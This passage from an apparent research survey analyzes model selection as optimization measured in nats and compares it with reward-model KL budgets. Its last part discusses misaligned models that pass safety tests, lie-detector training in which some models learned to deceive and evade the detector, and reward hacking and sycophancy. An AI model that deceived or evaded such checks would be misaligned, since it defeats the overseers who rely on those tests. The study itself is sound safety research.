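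| Procedure | Runs trained | Largest density ratio | Limit in nats | Limit for independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete runs | 8 | 8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Best of 40 complete runs | 40 | 40 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Best of 8, five times in a row | 40 short runs | 32,768 | 10.4 | 6.0 |

If the stages are equally long, the 40 short runs take as much computing as eight complete ones, but they raise the bound on divergence from 2.1 nats to 10.4.

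The average gain grows as well. Suppose each stage adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the model's quality, and the test measures quality exactly. In each stage, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. After five stages, the model is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean complete run. Choosing once among 40 complete runs gives 2.2, and reaching 3.2 would take about 800 runs.

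Selecting at several stages can make a rare flaw much more common. Suppose a flaw requires five separate developments, one in each stage, and each has a 6.3% chance of happening. A single run then has the flaw one time in a million. If the test favors each development as it appears, choosing among eight candidates at every stage raises the chance of the flaw to 1.1%. A single choice among 40 complete runs can raise it to at most 40 in a million. But if the test responds only to the finished flaw, the first four selections don't promote it, and choosing at every stage raises the chance to at most eight in a million.

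### Counting several sweeps

A *sweep* is a set of runs that try different values of a setting, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. If the developer starts each sweep from the previous sweep's winner, the number of draws is the product of the numbers of candidates in the sweeps. It is the sum if the developer instead makes one final choice among all the candidates.

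For example, a developer tries six learning rates and keeps the best, then tries four dataset sizes with that learning rate, then trains five seeds with the best combination. This takes 15 runs, but the factor is 6 × 4 × 5 = 120, or 4.8 nats. If the developer had kept all 15 models and chosen once at the end, the factor would be 15, or 2.7 nats. The baseline in the first case is a model with a randomly chosen learning rate, dataset size and seed. Runs with different settings follow different distributions, so the smaller formula applies only to the choice among seeds.

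Choosing the best checkpoint of each seed and then the best seed takes as many draws as choosing once among all the checkpoints. Three seeds with ten checkpoints each give 30 candidates, for a bound of log 30 ≈ 3.4 nats, because the developer has trained every combination.

The number of draws includes the candidates that lost, even if nobody recorded their scores. If a developer trains seeds until one looks good enough, the factor is the average number of runs this takes, even when the first seed succeeds, as with retrying answers. A sweep adds nothing to the count if its results don't affect which model is released.

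The count also includes candidates judged by impression. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a sweep over learning rates and dataset sizes, from which the team took the setting that did best on its development tests. The team also relied on its own impressions, or "vibe tests", and almost uniformly preferred a model that gave shorter answers, although it scored lower on some benchmarks.

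### Using the same test again

Reusing a test doesn't change the limit on how far selection can move the model from the base distribution, because that limit depends only on the number of candidates. Scoring the same 40 models on the same test again yields the same winner. Scoring them on ten different tests leaves the limit at log 40 nats, because the developer is still choosing one of those 40 models.

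Reusing the same test does affect how far one can trust the winner's score. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions that a model gets right or wrong. A model's score then differs from its true accuracy by chance, with a standard deviation σ of at most 1.6 points. Russo and Zou proved that selection inflates the winner's score by at most σ√(2 × nats) on average. This limit is 4.3 points after a single choice among 40 models. It is 7.2 points after five rounds of best-of-8 on the same questions, because each round can again favor models that happen to suit those questions.

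A developer can remove this bias by testing the final model on 1,000 fresh questions. Using fresh questions in every round also prevents lucky scores in one round from carrying over to the next, but the model can still have diverged from the base distribution by up to 10.4 nats. If that divergence came from exploiting a weakness common to all the tests, such as a preference for long answers, new questions of the same kind won't reveal it.

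### When the results change the recipe

The number of draws no longer limits divergence from the original recipe when a developer uses test results to change that recipe. Suppose five models all do badly on questions about tax. The developer adds training data about tax, trains five more, and keeps the best of the ten. Any given model is still at most ten times as likely to be chosen this way as by a random pick from the ten. But half of the ten come from a recipe designed around the test results, so the log 10 limit doesn't apply to divergence from the original recipe.

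In an extreme case, the developer adds the test questions and answers to the training data and trains one more model. With two candidates, log n is only 0.69 nats. But the original recipe would practically never produce a model that knows all the answers, so the true divergence from that recipe has no useful limit. The theorem by Tang and colleagues rules out such cases by assuming that the candidates don't depend on the prompts used to evaluate them.

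Some changes to the recipe can still be counted. If the developer prepares 16 data mixtures in advance and uses the results to decide which one to train on next, the decision adds at most log 16, or about 2.8 nats, to the divergence relative to choosing a mixture at random. The bound doesn't apply when engineers study the failures and invent a remedy, because nobody can list the remedies they might have invented. Once the new recipe is fixed, its seeds are independent draws again, and the count starts over with the new recipe as the base distribution.

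Changing the recipe in response to results is a normal part of development. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training a family of open models, describes combining the training mixtures that worked best for individual skills, then adding or removing datasets to improve the skills that lagged. The team trained several seeds of the recipe only after it was finished. The log n bound covers the choice among those seeds but not the work on the mixture.

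*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, shows how hard it can be to keep to a plan for choosing a checkpoint. Before the pilot runs, the developers decided that an eligible checkpoint had to translate about as well as an earlier version, use tools at least as well, and pass tests on its identity and its handling of users in crisis. Among the eligible checkpoints, they would take the earliest whose chat score was within 2 points of the best.

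No checkpoint was eligible, so the developers waived one of the identity questions and took the checkpoint from step 700, which still fails it. If the checkpoints already existed, changing the selection rule did not raise the limit on divergence, which holds for any rule. But the developers also trained a revised repair round after the test meant to stop it had failed. That decision added candidates outside the original plan, and log n doesn't account for it. The developers list five such departures from the plan and state that their development results are not independent tests.

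The largest laboratories also test models during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company takes "snapshots" at various points in training and that the reported results come from the final one unless otherwise specified. A company that always releases the final snapshot is not selecting among checkpoints, so the divergence is zero regardless of how many there are. Releasing the snapshot that scores best gives a divergence of at most the log of the number of snapshots.

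A third possibility is that the scores influence later training. *nostalgebraist's shortform* interprets the system card for the earlier Claude 4 models this way: the company runs the same evaluations on many snapshots, uses the results to guide training, and stops once enough of them pass. The stopping rule is nostalgebraist's inference and isn't stated in the card. If the inference is right, counting snapshots would greatly understate the optimization, since each result could change what the next snapshot is trained on.

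### How many candidates developers compare

The published candidate counts give small limits in nats. The table lists the limit for choosing one candidate, and the smaller limit where the candidates are seeds of one recipe.

| Choice | Candidates | log n, in nats | Limit for independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters, seeds | 3 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters, seeds | 5 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
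| Paritok-4B, last checkpoints compared | 5 | 1.61 | does not apply |
| Google, private variants on Chatbot Arena | 10 | 2.30 | does not apply |
| Meta, private variants on Chatbot Arena | 27 | 3.30 | does not apply |
| Meta, including the leaderboard for images | 43 | 3.76 | does not apply |

The Tulu 3 team chose among seeds after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The smaller model's five seeds averaged between 59.8 and 60.1, and the best was only 0.2 points above the mean. The larger model's three seeds scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the best was 1.1 points above the mean. The larger model gained more, even though its bound was lower (log 3 nats instead of log 5), because its seeds differed more. Averaging the parameters of two seeds gave 60.2 for the smaller model and 72.5 for the larger, about the same as the best single runs.

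The Chatbot Arena figures come from Singh and colleagues, who tracked private variants from January to March 2025. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard. The number of draws is 43 only if all of them competed for a single release. If Meta made a separate choice on each leaderboard, the limits on divergence are log 27 ≈ 3.3 nats and log 16 ≈ 2.8 nats. The variants probably differed in more than their seeds, so the baseline is a random pick among them. If Meta used early votes to build later variants, the count is too low.

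To see how much two real candidates can differ, Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that had both done well in internal tests. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but they say in one place that 10 variants add about 100 points to the best score and in another that 20 variants add about 50. The two figures can't both be right, because the expected maximum rises with the number of variants. If variants' scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second implies 27. A gap of 38 points between two variants would be typical for a standard deviation of about 34, which is closer to the second figure, though a single pair is weak evidence.

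### How much the candidates differ

How far selection moves the outcome depends on how much the candidates vary and whether the test can detect the difference. Models with almost the same test score can behave quite differently elsewhere.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial parameters of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

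McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will decide that it does. Accuracy on these swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%. Choosing the best of the 100 runs by standard test score would allow up to 3.6 nats of divergence and gain at most 1.2 points on that test over the worst run. If standard scores are unrelated to accuracy on swapped sentences, the winner would on average do no better on them than a randomly chosen run.

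Small differences between seeds can also be mostly luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs each of a smaller and a larger version of BERT. For the smaller version, the seeds in the top 15% on one set of questions did only 0.09% better than average on another. Keeping only the top 15% produces a divergence of 1.9 nats from the base distribution, and nearly all of it came from selecting models that happened to suit the first set.

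The study explains this by separating real differences between seeds from noise due to the limited set of test questions. The smaller model's error rate on the test had a standard deviation of 0.80% across seeds, but the estimated standard deviation of its error rate on all possible questions of the same kind was only 0.21%, so real differences made up about 7% of the variance. For the larger version, the two figures were 2.24% and 2.08%, so about 86% of the variance was real, and the same 1.9 nats of selection would have found better models.

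Some training methods fail outright on some seeds. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports results from DPO training in which the model's own answers are compared and labeled during training, with three seeds per setting. In one setting, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won harmlessness comparisons at an average rate of 0.737, with a standard deviation of 0.387. Two runs near 0.96 and one near 0.29 would give these figures. A different way of choosing which answers to label gave an average of 0.965, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

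When failures are easy to detect, choosing among a few seeds avoids most of them. If one run in three collapses and the test can detect it, the best of three seeds is a collapsed model only one time in 27. The KL divergence of the selected model's distribution from the base distribution is at most 0.43 nats.

Safety behavior varies between runs in ways that an average score does not show. In the jailbreak study, the refusal patterns of models from different pretraining seeds had a correlation of 0.811, averaged over 25 data recipes. Changing the data recipe as well lowered the correlation only to 0.779. Models from different pretraining runs had the same most effective attack template, out of 91, in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the post-training seed changed.

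The average failure rate varied too. A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes' averages differed from each other. As a result, comparing two recipes by training one model from each gave the opposite order from comparing six-model averages 23.4% of the time. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the researchers could not say whether larger ones vary as much.

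Emergent misalignment also depends on the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, using several seeds for each, and only two became misaligned consistently. If a model becomes misaligned with only some seeds, choosing among them could make a real difference to its behavior, provided the selection test measures misalignment.

Other experiments have found less variety. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach different solutions to one narrow training task by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict detailed alignment scores after training from the model's internal activity beforehand, which suggests that the starting model already determined much of the outcome. In a setup like theirs,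 a developer could train many more runs, raising log n, without finding a better-aligned model.

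## Can nats of model selection be compared with reward-model budgets?

Choosing the best of 100 checkpoints produces a divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base distribution. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning on summaries, true reward started to drop at around 10 nats. By that comparison, choosing among 100 checkpoints looks safe, and so does choosing among 10,000, where the divergence is at most 9.2 nats.

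The two figures aren't comparable. The 10 nats in the reward-model budget are counted per response, relative to the model before reinforcement learning, whereas the 4.6 nats from model selection are counted once for the whole model, relative to whatever the training run produced. The gain in quality per nat also differs.

### One choice covers every response

KL budgets for reward models, such as the one Aouad and colleagues use, are averages over prompts, so a model at 10 nats diverges from its starting point by about 10 nats per answer. Over 1,000 answers to separate prompts, that adds up to about 10,000 nats.

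A developer who selects a model makes one choice, which affects all of the model's later answers. A model generates answers by the same random process however the developer chose it. By the data processing inequality, this process can't increase the divergence between selecting a model and picking one at random from the same candidates. A record of every answer the selected model will ever give therefore diverges by at most 4.6 nats from the same record for a randomly picked model, regardless of how many answers the records contain.

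The factor-n limit also applies to the whole record of answers. Suppose a reader knows both distributions and starts with even odds on whether the developer selected the model from 100 candidates or picked it at random. However many answers she reads, the odds in favor of selection never exceed 100 to 1. If the developer instead applies best-of-100 to each answer separately, each answer adds 3.6 nats of evidence on average, and two answers are usually enough to push the odds past 100 to 1.

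| Procedure | Nats for one answer, at most | Nats for 1,000 answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among 100 models | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Best-of-100 on each answer | 4.6 | 4,605 |
| Reinforcement learning to 10 nats per answer | 10 | 10,000 |

Dividing 4.6 nats by 1,000 answers doesn't show that model selection is almost harmless, because a single selection can change every answer. Suppose one model in 100 from a recipe recommends a certain product in every answer, the others never do, and the test rewards the recommendation. There is then a 63% chance that the best of 100 models is one that recommends the product, and the divergence is 2.27 nats. Suppose instead that a single model recommends the product in a random 1% of its answers, and the developer applies best-of-100 to each answer with the same preference. Each answer then has a 63% chance of containing the recommendation, but the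 divergence is 2.27 nats per answer, or 2,270 nats for 1,000 answers.

In both cases, 1,000 answers contain 634 recommendations on average. Choosing a model achieves this with a thousandth of the nats because a single draw determines all the answers. Total nats are therefore a poor measure of how much the average answer changes.

### The two counts start from different places

Reward-model curves measure divergence from one fixed model, the model before optimization. The nats of model selection are measured from the distribution of models that a training recipe produces or, for checkpoints, from a randomly picked checkpoint. Those models may already be far from the fixed one, as in the reinforcement learning runs that Wang and colleagues took to 64 nats per response.

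For any answer, the log of its total density ratio splits into two parts:

log( selected / start ) = log( selected / recipe ) + log( recipe / start )

The log of the ratio selected/recipe never exceeds log n. The log of the ratio recipe/start can be any size, and selection changes its average by favoring some models over others.

Suppose a developer trains against a reward model and saves five checkpoints, which lie 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 nats per response from the starting model, and true reward peaks at 10 nats. If the developer selects by the reward model's score, which is still rising, they will choose the last checkpoint, 15 nats past the peak. If human judges select, and judge well, they will choose the checkpoint at the peak. Either choice amounts to at most log 5, or 1.6, nats of selection. Adding 1.6 to the average distance of 15 gives 16.6, but the selected checkpoint is at 25 nats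 in the first case and 10 in the second.

The judges' choice is also closer to the starting model than a random pick would be. Selecting a checkpoint on a trustworthy test can undo overoptimization, even though it adds nats of selection.

There isn't an agreed way to add nats across stages of training either. The limits for successive selections simply add. But in their calculation for repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues assume that the square roots add, so nine nats followed by four make (3 + 2)² = 25.

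### How much quality a nat gains

The square-root limit also applies to selecting among models. The average gain is at most σ√(2 × nats), where σ is now the spread in true quality between candidate models, which can be small. Suppose accuracy across seeds of one training recipe follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 100 seeds is then on average 2.51 × 0.5 = 1.25 points above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 1.9 points above it. The developer gets the full gain only if the test ranks the seeds perfectly. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 100 would be 12.5 points above the mean for the same number of nats.

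Real tests make mistakes, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much of a winner's lead is real. They study systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the rewrite that scores best. Their candidates are therefore instructions for a fixed model, but the calculation applies to any candidates. Because all of them answer the same questions, any error they share, such as an unusually easy set of questions, has no effect on the ranking. If s is the standard deviation of true quality and e is that of the error that differs between candidates, the winner's real lead over the average candidate is

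real lead = κ × s² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, or 2.51 for n = 100.

Suppose that for any two seeds, there are 100 questions out of 1,000 that only one of them gets right. Then e is about 0.7 points. If s is 0.5, the best of 100 seeds appears to lead the average seed by 2.2 points, but only 0.7 of those points are real. Using ten times as many questions would raise the real lead to 1.1 points without adding any nats. Reaching the same real lead with the original 1,000 questions would take about 100 times as many seeds, or 10,000.

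Hu and Tang checked the formula on small Qwen models by choosing the best of four rewrites on some questions and scoring it on others. Across nine settings and tests of 8 to 256 questions, the predicted share of the winner's lead that was real differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. The formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because the differences then weren't normally distributed. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real, depending on the setting.

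If the candidates are equally good, all the nats of selection reflect luck. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a developer makes 50 comparisons between equally good models on the same 200 cases. The winner scores 92% on those cases and 86% on 200 untouched ones. The choice can use up to 3.9 nats, none of which improves the model. For 50 candidates with independent errors, the normal approximation gives an overstatement of 5.5 points, close to the 6 points in the example.

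### Experiments with trained models

A few experiments have selected among trained models and then measured the winner on data not used in the choice. *Identical Runs, Different Results*, by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), comes closest to giving a curve of true quality against n. They asked AI coding agents to improve a working program that trains a model to predict whether a flight will leave late. Six pairings of agent and language model each made 52 attempts under identical settings. The agents could test their models on 100,000 flights from 2006, and the researchers scored the results on a million other flights from the same year. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen on-time one.

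Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated what a team would get by making n attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules on using data, and keeping whichever of the rest scored best on the 100,000 flights. The median result of a single attempt was 0.7412. The table adds the divergence for n independent draws and the gain divided by the square root of that divergence.

| Attempts (n) | Divergence in nats, at most | Gain in median AUC on unseen flights | Gain divided by √nats |
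|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | +0.0081 | 0.0123 |
| 5 | 0.81 | +0.0114 | 0.0127 |
| 10 | 1.40 | +0.0136 | 0.0115 |

The last column is nearly constant, so the gain grew roughly with the square root of the nats. With 100,000 flights, the test ranked a pairing's attempts almost exactly as the million hidden flights did, and a team choosing on the hidden flights would have done no better.

When the researchers scored the same models on a million flights from 2007, the gain from choosing the best of three fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The standard deviation of quality across attempts was 0.0060 on the new flights, down from 0.0107, and the rankings for the two years had a correlation of only 0.38. Multiplying 0.0060 by 0.38 and by 0.85, the expected maximum of three normal draws, gives 0.0019, which is close to the observed gain. Selection used the same number of nats for both years. The study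 covers a single task, and the researchers devised the selection rule after seeing the scores.

In language-model fine-tuning, the gain from selecting a checkpoint has been too small to detect. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 training runs with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints each. Within a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points of accuracy. They selected the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the test questions and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The selected checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to select it and 0.05 points better (interval −0.22 to +0.34) on the other.

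Larger validation sets helped a little. On mathematics, choosing with about 300 examples instead of 32 raised accuracy on new questions by 0.32 points, but the chosen checkpoint was still only 0.01 points better than the final one. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was about 0.7 points worse than not choosing. Choosing a checkpoint uses at most log 31, or 3.4 nats, well below 10.

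Chang and colleagues measure gains against the final checkpoint, which a developer would otherwise release. The gains could differ if measured against a random pick among the checkpoints, which is the baseline for the log n bound.

An experiment at Google DeepMind matches the case of 100 candidates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For each probe design, they trained 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Because the seeds are independent, the divergence is at most 3.6 nats. The selected seed's weighted test error was lower than that of the seed ranked in the middle on validation by 0.008 on average across designs, but the median improvement was only 0.003.

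Changing the probe's design reduced error far more than selecting a seed on validation data. The median seed of the best design had an error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the simplest. The seeds did differ in quality, since the best seed on the test data was often much better than the one picked on validation data. The researchers couldn't see this difference in the validation data because they had deliberately put very long prompts and jailbreaks only in the test data.

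More candidates can also make the selected model worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed seven large collections of experiments in which developers train many models with different settings and keep the one with the best validation score. They checked whether each search had earlier chosen a model that did better on separate test data than its final choice. Among searches that had found some real improvement, about 60% had lost none of it by the end. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first model tried.

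One of these collections has 14,400 searches, each of which tried 500 randomly drawn settings, so the divergence from selection was at most 5.2 nats. The odds that a search had passed over a better earlier choice rose with the number of settings tried and then leveled off. The odds were about half as high with 5,000 examples in the dataset as with 500. The point at which further selection does damage therefore depends on how much data the developer has for judging the candidates, which the number of nats doesn't measure.

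### What carries over from reward models

The factor-n limit applies unchanged to model selection. In the flight experiment, 10 of 312 attempts broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Some trained on labeled flights meant only for evaluation, and others computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. If a team drew ten attempts at random and kept the highest-scoring one without checking the rules, it would end up with a rule-breaking model at least 20% of the time, compared with 3% for a single attempt. With independent draws, that chance could be at most 28%.

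The square-root shape also carries over if the candidates' quality doesn't have heavy tails, and so does the division of a winner's lead into quality and luck. Both follow from the mathematics of picking a maximum, which is the same for sentences and trained models.

The constants α and β from the scaling laws don't carry over to model selection, because they describe how one family of reward models departs from one gold model. A rough equivalent of α is the gain divided by both √nats and the spread between candidates. For the best of three flight models, it is about 1.15 on flights from the same year and 0.56 on flights from the next year. For the fine-tuning checkpoints, it is close to zero.

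There is even less reason to expect the same β, because β comes mostly from answers unlike the reward models' training data. A fixed set of test questions has no training data, so its systematic errors have other sources, such as models that have found a shortcut. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves leave out deliberate manipulation of the proxy, which their 2022 models could not do.

The location of the peak cannot be transferred either, because it depends on which outputs the proxy overrates as well as on how large its errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this with two proxies for the same small set of outputs, both with the same maximum gap between proxy and true reward. The base distribution has an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare in the base distribution, so selection first raises true reward to about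 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.10. The other overrates an output that is already common, so selection lowers true reward from the start.

A peak can also come well before 10 nats. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), language models wrote programs that search for patterns in DNA, and the researchers scored each program on a small proxy test and a larger benchmark. The two scores agreed for most programs but diverged near the top. In a pool of 114 independent attempts, the program with the best proxy score was pathological. Choosing it adds at most log 114, or 4.7 nats, of divergence, about the same as choosing among 100 checkpoints.

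Finding a peak at 10 nats by selecting among models would take about 60,000 independent training runs, which is infeasible for large language models. A developer can check a smaller range by scoring the winning models for several values of n on questions not used to select them.

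## Does selecting on a safety test yield safer models?

Selecting on a safety test gives safer models if high-scoring models are less often misaligned than low-scoring ones. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend, perhaps only when nobody is checking. If misaligned models tend to score higher, selection makes a misaligned model more likely. Adding candidates strengthens the effect in either direction, so a developer can't tell from the number of nats alone whether selection is helping.

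### Retrying until a model passes

Alignment researchers discuss this question with a thought experiment. A developer has a list of training ideas, and 10% of the models they produce are aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer trains a model with a random idea from the list, discards it if it fails the test, and repeats until one passes.

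Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% without the test.

Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. The thought experiment assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has almost the same parameters as some misaligned model that passes, so training can remove the penalty with a small change that leaves the model misaligned. The probable result is that every model passes and 10% are aligned, as before. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10% figure is only likely, because nobody can be sure how a penalty changes training.

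| Type of model | Share of all runs | Share after retrying until one passes | Share after training against the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, passes | 9% | 50% | 10% |
| Aligned, fails | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Misaligned, passes | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| Misaligned, fails | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Divergence from the base distribution | 0 | 1.7 nats | at least 2.1 nats |

Since 18% of runs pass the test, retrying until one passes takes 5.6 runs on average and diverges from the base distribution by 1.7 nats (minus the log of the pass rate). Training against the test diverges only slightly more, yet leaves 90% of models misaligned, compared with 50% for retrying. Retrying makes every passing model 5.6 times as common, so half of the passing models are still aligned. Training against the test makes misaligned passing models ten times as common and aligned ones only 1.1 times as common.

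Retrying also makes misalignment harder to detect. Misaligned models that pass the test make up 9% of all runs but 50% of the models the developer keeps. Misalignment is less common among the kept models than among all runs, but the remaining misaligned models are all ones the test misses, so running it again would not catch them.

Training more models can't raise the chance of picking an aligned one above 50%. If the developer trains a fixed number of models and picks one that passes, or any of them if none does, the chance is 32% with five runs, 43% with ten and 49% with twenty. A second test with the same accuracy would help more if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. A model that passed both would then be aligned 90% of the time, and finding one would take 11 runs on average, or 2.4 nats. If the second test made the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 50%.

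### Runs that fail together

The calculation assumes each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. Real training ideas come from a small community that shares data, methods and assumptions, so they may well succeed or fail together.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy enough that 20% of the ideas work or so hard that none do. The average is still 10%, but retrying until a model passes now produces an aligned model only 35% of the time. A model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned with probability 50%, but one that passes after ten failures is aligned with probability 19%, because ten failures suggest that none of the ideas work. In the original version, earlier failures made no difference because the attempts were independent and the success rate was known.

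The share of aligned models may also be far below 10%, and the test may be much worse. Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows how the two combine:

odds of alignment after passing = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

In the thought experiment, a model's odds of being aligned start at 1 to 9, and passing the test multiplies them by 9. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, retrying until a model passes gives a 2% chance that it is aligned. With the same 1% base rate and the original test, the chance is 8%. In either case, a developer who followed the procedure would release a misaligned model more than nine times out of ten.

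### When training on the test can do better

Other researchers reply that training on a test can raise the share of aligned models by more than it weakens the test. Training changes both factors in the formula, and only their product matters. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, the developer would do as well as by retrying, even if the test no longer gave any information. Training would also take one run instead of 5.6.

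Suppose there are two independent tests. Selecting on both gives a 90% chance that the chosen model is aligned. Training on one and selecting on the other gives a 50% chance if training leaves the share of aligned models at 10%, but a 90% chance if training raises that share to 50%. In the second case, finding a model that passes takes two runs on average, compared with 11 when selecting on both tests.

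The case for training on the test is strongest early on, because a weak model may be unable to fake a test that a more capable one could fake easily, and values instilled early may persist as the model becomes more capable. But training on some tests can lower the share of aligned models. If a test rewards models for admitting few mistakes, a mostly aligned model with small flaws may find it harder to pass than a misaligned one that never admits any.

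If each run has an 18% chance of passing, a developer who can afford only three runs has a 55% chance that none passes. The developer could use early runs to learn which training ideas are bad and drop them, which should work better than drawing from the same list again. But the log n bound wouldn't cover that change to the recipe.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested what happens when a safety check influences training. Cundy and Gleave built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question, and trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activity. The detector influenced which answer the training data marked as better. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1, so the simulated judge preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. A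 model would therefore score highest by lying without triggering the detector.

Some models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, deceived in over 85% of answers and evaded the detector. But GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model was strong enough. With DPO, in which the model doesn't generate its own answers during training, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

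So a misaligned model that passes the test may exist, as the thought experiment assumes, but training does not always reach it. GRPO could find undetected lies through exploration, but a strong KL penalty kept the trained model close to a mostly honest starting model. Cundy and Gleave started from models that had already received honesty training, and they warn that results might differ with other starting models.

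### Which direction selection pushes

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a general condition for how selection affects misalignment. Let η(s) be the probability that a candidate with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, picking the top scorer from n independent candidates gives a misaligned one at least as often as picking at random, and the rate never falls as n grows. If η never rises with the score, picking the top scorer gives a misaligned one at most as often as picking at random, and the rate never rises as n grows.

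The proof uses the fact that a larger pool tends to have a higher top score. The chance that the winner is misaligned is the average of η over the winner's possible scores. A larger pool therefore raises this chance if η increases with the score and lowers it if η decreases.

For example, suppose misalignment rises linearly from 5% among the lowest-ranked candidates to 15% among the highest, an average of 10%. The winner of best-of-4 is misaligned 13% of the time, and the winner of best-of-16 14.4%. If misalignment instead falls from 15% to 5%, the winners are misaligned 7% and 5.6% of the time. In the thought experiment, 99% of the models that fail are misaligned, compared with 50% of those that pass, so η slopes downward and selection helps.

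Africa and Mani describe this condition as "if and only if", but their proof covers only curves that never change direction. The density ratio of best-of-n gives a more general condition. For a candidate at rank u, the ratio is n·u^(n−1). Its average under the base distribution is 1, so the change in the misalignment rate equals the covariance between the ratio and misalignment. Selection therefore raises the misalignment rate at a given n if misaligned candidates tend to have higher values of u^(n−1). As n grows, u^(n−1) becomes negligible except at the very top ranks, so selection can help at small n and do harm at large n if the curve falls over most of its range but rises at the top.

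### Large effects with no selection

Africa and Mani then tested how much selection contributes in practice. They studied *consistency training*, which trains a model to give similar outputs across different samples or wordings, usually with its own answers as the labels. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave. This produced 108 models, each with one of four faults: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored), emergent misalignment, sycophancy (agreeing with users' wrong answers), or reliance on misleading patterns in the data. They applied seven consistency methods to these models and measured each fault again.

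| Fault | Share of runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Misleading patterns | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Several of the methods choose among candidate answers. One samples three and keeps the one with the highest average log probability per token under the model. If selection caused the changes, η should vary clearly with the score, but for most combinations of fault and method it differed by less than 10 percentage points from the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to the highest. For reward hacking in a 70-billion-parameter model, misalignment ranged from 47% to 56%, so even a very large n could have raised the rate by only a few points above the average.

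Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 for an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned reward hacking. Training on a single answer per prompt, with no selection, worked about as well as any other number, lowering reward hacking by 22 points under one method and 17 under another. Selection from one candidate contributes zero nats, so the log n bound does not cover these changes. They came from fine-tuning the model on model-written labels, whose prompts and style differed from those of the training that had taught it to reward hack.

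In a control experiment, four smaller models were trained on their own single most likely answers, with no scoring. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. But sycophancy rose by 4.2 points under the method that keeps the most likely of three answers, and also rose when an outside reward model chose the answers. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection drive the increase in sycophancy, while fine-tuning on the model's own outputs explains most of the improvement in the other faults.

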